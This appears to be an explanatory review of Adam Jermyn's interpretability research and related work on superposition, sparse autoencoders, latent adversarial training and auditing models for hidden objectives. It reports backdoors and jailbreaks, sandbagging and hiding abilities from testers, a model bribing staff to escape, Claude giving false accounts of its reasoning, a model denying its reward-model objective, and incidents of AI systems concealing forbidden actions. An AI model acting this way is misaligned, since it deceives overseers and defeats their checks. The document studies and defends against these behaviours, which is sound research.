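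The monosemantic neurons let Jermyn work out what the network was doing. A typical one gives no output until its feature appears to have a strength of about 0.4, since anything weaker is probably interference. When the features were four times rarer, interference was less common and the threshold fell to about 0.3. Where a feature has two neurons, the second lets the network respond more accurately to strong signals. Another 65 neurons stayed polysemantic, and together they raised every output slightly. The network had 33 polysemantic neurons when the input had 32 numbers, and 65 when it had 64. Jermyn could explain why the two counts were close, but not why there was always at least one more of these neurons than input numbers.

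These results depend on having plenty of neurons. Starting with negative biases slightly lowered the loss in networks with more than 512 neurons, but slightly raised it in those with 256 to 512. Language models probably have far more features than neurons, which would put them in the range where negative biases raise the loss. Wider layers also need more computing power. Jermyn tried to reduce this by removing connections at random, but performance fell so much that ordinary networks did better with the same computing power.

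The method was also fragile. In the absolute-value task, more monosemantic networks had a lower loss, but starting with negative biases produced them reliably only when combined with a high learning rate or a slower drift in the biases. In the main task, almost no monosemantic neurons remained once a typical example had about twice as many active features as input numbers.

Jermyn and colleagues tried several techniques but never worked out how the most polysemantic networks functioned, even though the networks had only two layers and the researchers had made up the features themselves. This may be the paper's most discouraging result for anyone hoping to understand a language model neuron by neuron.

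In their piece on learning curves, Jermyn and Shlegeris also look at the path that training takes, and try to explain why the loss often stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly. They suggest this happens when several parts of a network have to be right at once. Suppose a network has to learn two lists of numbers, and its score depends on the products of their entries. The push towards the correct first list is proportional to how closely the current second list resembles the correct one, and vice versa. Random lists barely resemble the correct ones, so both pushes start out weak, but as each list improves, the other is learned faster. In experiments with lists of 100 numbers, the flat stretch disappeared when the target combined 100 such pairs, because a random start was then close to something useful. It came back when Jermyn switched to Adam, a widely used training algorithm,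 which his theory did not predict. The idea is convincing for small problems, but their closest test to a language model used only one simplified component with an artificial loss.

### Why the field turned to decomposition

Elhage and colleagues described two main ways to deal with superposition: developers could train models without it, or researchers could take an ordinary model and work out its features afterwards. Working out the features afterwards doesn't affect the model's performance. Training without superposition probably would reduce performance, because language models store many features that come up less than once in a million words or word fragments, and superposition makes room for them. Jermyn, Hubinger and Schiefer wrote in a comment on the paper that, at least in some limits, monosemanticity might not reduce performance.

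By late 2023 the Anthropic team, now including Jermyn, had largely given up on preventing polysemantic neurons in language models. Bricken and colleagues reported that neurons could stay polysemantic even in networks where only one neuron was allowed to fire at a time, which makes superposition impossible. They traced this to training, which penalises a language model according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next word. The penalty is therefore very large when that probability is close to zero.

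Suppose two features are equally common, and each predicts a different word out of 1,000. If one neuron fires for both, the model can give each word a probability of one half, for an average cross-entropy loss of 0.69. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model predicts that word perfectly but has to guess among all 1,000 for the second, with a loss of 6.9. The average is then about 3.5, so cross-entropy strongly favors the polysemantic neuron. Jermyn's toy networks used squared error, which doesn't necessarily create this preference. The team turned instead to dictionary learning, which splits a model's activations into features after training.

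In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out a difficulty with decomposition: when features are in superposition, the connections between them are too. Even someone with a perfect list of features would find many connections that exist only because the features share dimensions. These *interference weights* affect the model's output, but they don't improve it and may make it worse.

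The Anthropic researchers trained two toy networks on the same task, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from different random starts. The useful connections were strongly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic version, the useful connections and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights would not separate the two. Testing every connection by removing it would work in principle, but a model with ten million features has 100 trillion possible connections, and the team expects it may eventually need billions of features.

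Partly for this reason, Anthropic's attribution graphs trace how features influenced one another in a single output. A general account of how a model works would have to deal with interference weights directly. Olah and colleagues think safety researchers can probably mostly ignore these weights, but they aren't fully convinced. Their note is preliminary and lists Jermyn among the people who recently influenced the team's thinking on the problem.

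### Training for interpretability again

A network without superposition would avoid this difficulty, and several groups have returned to trying to train one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a language model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For simple tasks, they could isolate small circuits that people could follow. Sparser models were easier to understand but less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is tiny for a language model. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that single weights also appear interpretable. It also cites a critique arguing that such circuits may be unfaithful, meaning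 they make sense to a reader but don't match what the full model does.

A project from October 2026 is closer to Jermyn's approach because it uses very wide layers and limits how many neurons can fire. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small language models on simple children's stories. Their main model has five layers of 8,192 neurons, but for each word or word fragment, only the eight most active neurons in a layer can pass anything on. To test how readable the neurons were, they had another model describe what made each one fire, then use that description to predict whether the neuron would fire on new examples. The predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. An ordinary model with equally wide layers scored only 67%, so most of the improvement came from limiting the number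 of active neurons.

This is good evidence that training can make neurons much cleaner in a model that learns from real sentences, despite the preference Bricken and colleagues described. It doesn't show that the neurons are fully monosemantic, because the test favours examples on which a neuron fires strongly and could miss weaker responses to unrelated things. Korznikov and colleagues raise a similar concern about an earlier Anthropic design, which reduced neurons' average activity but may only have hidden the mixing.

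The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to match the ordinary model's loss. When the researchers trained a narrower, ordinary layer to imitate a sparse one, the mixing returned, and each neuron in the narrower layer combined about 150 neurons from the sparse layer.

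## Looking inside models for deception

Before Jermyn tried to engineer networks with readable neurons, he proposed a way to deal with deception without having to interpret the network. *Latent Adversarial Training* suggests letting a second program alter a model's internal state until the model misbehaves, then training the misbehaviour away.

### The Agent and the Surgeon

Ordinary *adversarial training* searches for inputs that make a model fail, then trains the model to handle them. But some inputs are practically impossible to find. Jermyn's example is a model that behaves well until its input contains the solution to a hard cryptographic problem. Trainers can't write that prompt without solving the problem. If the network's activations record whether the solution has appeared, though, a program with access to them could change that record directly.

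He called the model in training the Agent and the program the Surgeon. Training repeats three steps:

1. The Agent processes an input x, producing activations s and an output y.
2. The Surgeon, with access to x, s and y, looks for a change δs to the activations that makes the output bad.
3. Training adjusts the Agent to behave well despite the change.

An unrestricted Surgeon would always win, because it could make a language model write "kill" just by pushing the final layer towards that word. This would teach the model nothing useful. Jermyn therefore wanted to stop the Surgeon from changing the last few layers, let it change perhaps 10% of the activations in any other layer, and limit the size of each change. He also wanted the Surgeon to be much simpler than the Agent, because a sophisticated Surgeon with its own goals might train the Agent to serve them.

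One reader objected that the cap could stop the Surgeon from flipping the switch. Suppose the switch is a single neuron whose activation is tiny until the solution appears and then becomes huge. A Surgeon limited to small changes couldn't flip it directly. It would need to find many small changes earlier in the network that together activate the neuron, which might be as hard as the cryptographic problem. Jermyn agreed, and suggested basing the cap on the largest activation the Agent could produce. His crudest bound was N^d for a network of d layers with N neurons each. For ten layers of 1,000 neurons that is 10^30, which is too large to restrict the Surgeon much, but he also gave a tighter bound calculated from the weights.

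Jermyn also thought the Surgeon had to make the model safe before it learned to deceive, since a deceptive model might scramble its own workings. His "weak suspicion" was that early deception would be a simple circuit that detects training, connected to a switch between good and bad behaviour. A reader pointed out that this assumes deception develops gradually, and that more capable models might skip this early stage. Jermyn accepted that this was an assumption, and thought a model assembled from pre-trained parts was more likely to become deceptive suddenly than one trained from scratch.

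Another reader, Jozdien, asked whether the training would push the Agent to make its internals harder to read. Stephen Casper, who later tested the method, replied that an agent could do this deliberately only if it knew its own activations and could control them. But even if the Agent didn't intend it, training could favour circuits that the Surgeon happens to miss. Jermyn conceded that this could happen. He hoped that training would instead produce a model that recognises a harmful thought and declines to act on it, but he had no argument that it would.

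### What the experiments found

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), Casper, Schulze and colleagues thank Jermyn for his post, and Paul Christiano and Hubinger for related ones. Computer vision researchers had used the basic technique, attacking hidden layers, since at least 2018. Casper and colleagues tested whether it protects against failures the trainers have not anticipated. They planted *trojans*, also called backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger, and then trained the models further on clean data without using the triggers.

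They judged each method by its trade-off between ordinary performance and robustness. In an image classifier, latent adversarial training improved this trade-off 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for 18 unfamiliar types of attack and for trojans triggered by a small patch. For trojans triggered by natural features, the advantage was only 1.5%, and in a text classifier it was about 1%.

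Results for the chatbot Llama-2-7B-chat were mixed. Latent training removed the same trojans better than the rival method on one dataset and worse on another. With some settings, every method made a trojan more entrenched. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), an Anthropic-led paper with Jermyn among its 39 authors, had already reported a case in which ordinary adversarial training strengthened a backdoor.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attacker a more specific job. Instead of making the output worse in any way it can, the attacker pushes the activations towards a chosen bad response, such as compliance with a harmful request. The researchers then measured how often *jailbreaks*, or attempts to get round a model's refusals, succeeded against Llama-3-8B:

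| Type of jailbreak | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Another model rewrites the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker adds an optimised string of characters | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

The last column also includes attacks on the layer that represents the input words, so its results can't be attributed to the deeper attacks alone. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. On Llama 2, the method did about as well as a leading defence while needing over 700 times fewer passes through the network.

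Sheshadri and colleagues also used targeted attacks to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger, and suggest that this solves the sleeper agent problem. That conclusion is too strong for the kind of deception Jermyn had in mind, because the trainers still needed a rough description of the bad behaviour to use as a target, and a planted backdoor doesn't obscure its own workings to avoid removal. Still, both sets of experiments show that training that starts after the unwanted behaviour is in the model can sometimes remove it, at least for simple trojans.

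### When a good test result is suspicious

In *Smoke without fire is scary* (2022), Jermyn imagines a lab that measures the abilities a model would need to deceive, such as awareness that it is in training. The scores rise as models get larger, then fall in the largest ones. The largest models might be safer, or they might have become good enough at deception to hide these abilities. Jermyn thought the second explanation more natural, since abilities rarely get worse with size.

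He suggested reading the models' internals, or slightly damaging the largest models, for example by switching off random neurons. Damage shouldn't make a model more capable, so a higher score afterwards would suggest that it had been hiding some of its ability. A lab could also test the models on very different data, which they might mistake for real use. Or it could check which abilities had declined, because it is hard to think of an innocent reason for a larger model to plan less well.

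A commenter, localdeity, objected that finding deception and not finding it can't both be evidence of deception. A worked example in the comments on *Smoke without fire is scary* answers most of this objection. Suppose a model is equally likely to be honest, a clumsy deceiver that the test always catches, or a skilled deceiver that it never catches. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model is deceptive falls from 2/3 to 1/2, but the chance that it is a skilled deceiver rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The size of the rise depends on the starting probabilities. If they were 90%, 9% and 1%, a clean test would raise the chance of skilled deception only from 1% to 1.1%. A clean result is therefore weak evidence by itself, and Jermyn's suspicion depends mainly on the fall in scores after a steady rise.

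Donald Hobson asked why a model able to fool its testers wouldn't already have taken over the world. Jermyn replied that some models might be able to hide their abilities but not to take over. He agreed with another reader that models might become good at hiding before they start trying to hide, which would leave no borderline models for the damage test to expose. The damage test therefore depends on the same assumption as the Surgeon, that deception develops gradually.

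Jermyn pointed out that a deceptive model could anticipate all these tests except reading its internals. He proposed that labs choose a "trusted level" of deceptive ability, stop relying on behavioural tests above it, and not deploy models that exceed it. He admitted that it would be hard to choose the level and to get labs to agree to it.

Five days earlier, in *It matters when the first sharp left turn happens*, he had asked how much warning researchers would get. A *sharp left turn* is a point where a model's abilities outgrow its alignment. If it first happens in weak models, researchers can study the failures safely. If it happens only in models far above human ability, they can use earlier, still-aligned models to help solve the problem. Jermyn thought a turn near human level would be worst, because researchers would have neither advantage. He also warned that a model might be dangerous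 before it was much use for research, for instance if it could make a pathogen from a known recipe.

A commenter replied that researchers could test human-level systems safely in a simulation by restricting what the systems knew and constantly monitoring their thoughts. Jermyn expected such systems to resemble language models trained on much of the internet, and thought a system might persuade or bribe someone in the lab to give it access to the outside world. He wrote that tools for monitoring its thoughts did not exist, and added, "I would feel much better about this problem if we had such tools". A few months later he joined the Anthropic team that was trying to build them.

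### Splitting activations into features

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the team's first large result with Jermyn, Bricken and colleagues used *dictionary learning* on a language model with one layer of 512 neurons. They trained a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rebuild the layer's activations a from a long list of possible features:

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a feature's direction, and each f is how strongly that feature is present. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the sum of the f values. The second penalty makes most features zero on any given input, so each active one is more likely to mean something specific. The researchers mostly studied a version with 4,096 features, eight times the number of neurons. Some features responded to Arabic script and others to DNA sequences.

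Jermyn was the rater in a blind comparison of these features with the original neurons. He scored 412 samples of activity on how confident, consistent and specific an explanation he could give. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he couldn't form a hypothesis. This evidence is limited because the only rater was on the team, but the gap was very large.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, including Jermyn, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using dictionaries of up to 34 million features. They found features related to deception and secrecy. When a user asked Claude to forget a word, it falsely replied that it had. When the researchers strengthened a feature for internal conflict, Claude repeated the word and explained that it couldn't forget. This shows that such features can affect honesty,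 but not that researchers could use them to detect a hidden plan. The researchers also didn't find features for everything the model knew. Claude could name every London borough, but they found features for only about 60% of them. Around 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never activated.

Jermyn reported work on that second problem in the team's informal bulletin. In January 2024, he and Adly Templeton described "ghost grads", a way to revive inactive features by training them to predict what the active ones had failed to rebuild. By April, other changes to training had left fewer than 1% of features inactive in the team's standard setup, and the team no longer used ghost grads. In February 2024, he, Templeton and two colleagues tried a different penalty, and the resulting dictionary rebuilt activations more accurately with the same number of active features. But its features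 were harder to interpret, so the better score did not mean it was more useful.

### Tracing one answer

A list of features doesn't show how a model uses them. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, which Jermyn posted in March 2025, introduces two Anthropic papers on attribution graphs. Each paper has more than two dozen authors, including Jermyn, but neither lists him as a core contributor.

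In one example, the researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They first trained a substitute for the model's neuron layers, built from 30 million sparse features. They ran the prompt, recorded which features were active and added correction terms wherever the substitute differed from the real model. Then they calculated how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer, discarded weak connections and grouped similar features by hand.

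In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A weaker path runs directly from Dallas to Austin. To check the graph, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones in the real model. The answer changed to Sacramento, as the graph predicted.

The same method showed Claude giving a false account of its reasoning. A user asked for five times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down, and said they had got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, as though it had calculated that value. The graph showed it working backwards from the user's 4 to find a number that would fit. The model's internal computation contradicted what it wrote, although this falls far short of long-term scheming.

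The researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, a graph captured only part of the computation, and analysing a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours. The graphs also don't show why the model attends to some earlier words and not others, so a hidden plan could be in the parts of the computation they miss.

### Finding a planted objective

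*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, tested more directly whether such tools could expose a deceptive model. Jermyn contributed to the paper, a collaboration between Anthropic's alignment and interpretability teams. The researchers trained a model to please *reward models*, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. They gave it invented documents describing 52 quirks that reward models supposedly favour, such as chocolate in recipes, and trained it to exploit most of them. The model then also exploited quirks it had only read about, and it usually denied that it was trying to please reward models.

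Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. In one successful approach, investigators used a sparse autoencoder to see which features were active when the model behaved oddly, then found the invented documents by searching the training data for text that activated the same features.

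This experiment is the best evidence in this group of studies that interpretability can help find an objective nobody has described to the investigators. But all the teams knew there was something to look for, and the successful ones also had the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done with the internals alone. The objective was also planted, and it may have been easier to find than one that develops in ordinary training, because narrow fine-tuning can leave strong traces in a model's activations, even on unrelated text.

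### The dispute over reliability

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that researchers should not expect high confidence from these methods. Dictionaries miss features and reconstruct activations imperfectly, so failing to find deception doesn't show that it is absent. He still thought interpretability was useful as one safeguard among several, since behavioural tests aren't reliable either. Jermyn's borderline cases illustrate Nanda's point, because a tool that catches clumsy deceivers can still miss skilled ones.

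DeepMind researchers had also reported disappointing results from sparse autoencoders that March. They tried to detect harmful intent in prompts using the features the autoencoders found, and compared this with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations. The probe did better, especially on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Anthropic researchers had found in 2024 that simple probes could predict almost perfectly when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, though they warned that planted backdoors might be unusually easy to detect.

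Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that in these tests, researchers already knew what they were looking for. Peng and colleagues (2025) argue that autoencoders are better for discovering unknown concepts than for detecting known ones. The auditing experiment fits this view, since the teams did not know what to train a probe to find. But for monitoring a known danger, there is currently better evidence for probes, which are also simpler.

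By the end of 2025, DeepMind's team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's shift to problems where researchers can measure progress on current models. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda cited Anthropic's work on *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic's researchers had weakened this recognition in a Claude Sonnet model by adjusting its activations, and simple adjustments worked better than complex methods. This is close to Jermyn's hope in 2022 of making a model mistake a test for real use.

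Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team once aimed mainly to explain fully how models work, but now favours research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. These results strengthen the case for looking inside models, even with imperfect tools.

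The team also develops quicker ways to read activations. Its *Jacobian lens* estimates which concepts a model represents partway through its computation by measuring how small changes at that point would affect later results. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version that groups similar activations and discards the groups that give poor readings. In the team's tests, this version revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

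Interpretability researchers now also help investigate real incidents. Lindsey mentions AI systems that attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and says that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Investigators already know which behaviour to explain, which makes their task easier than Jermyn's case of a model that has not yet done anything wrong.
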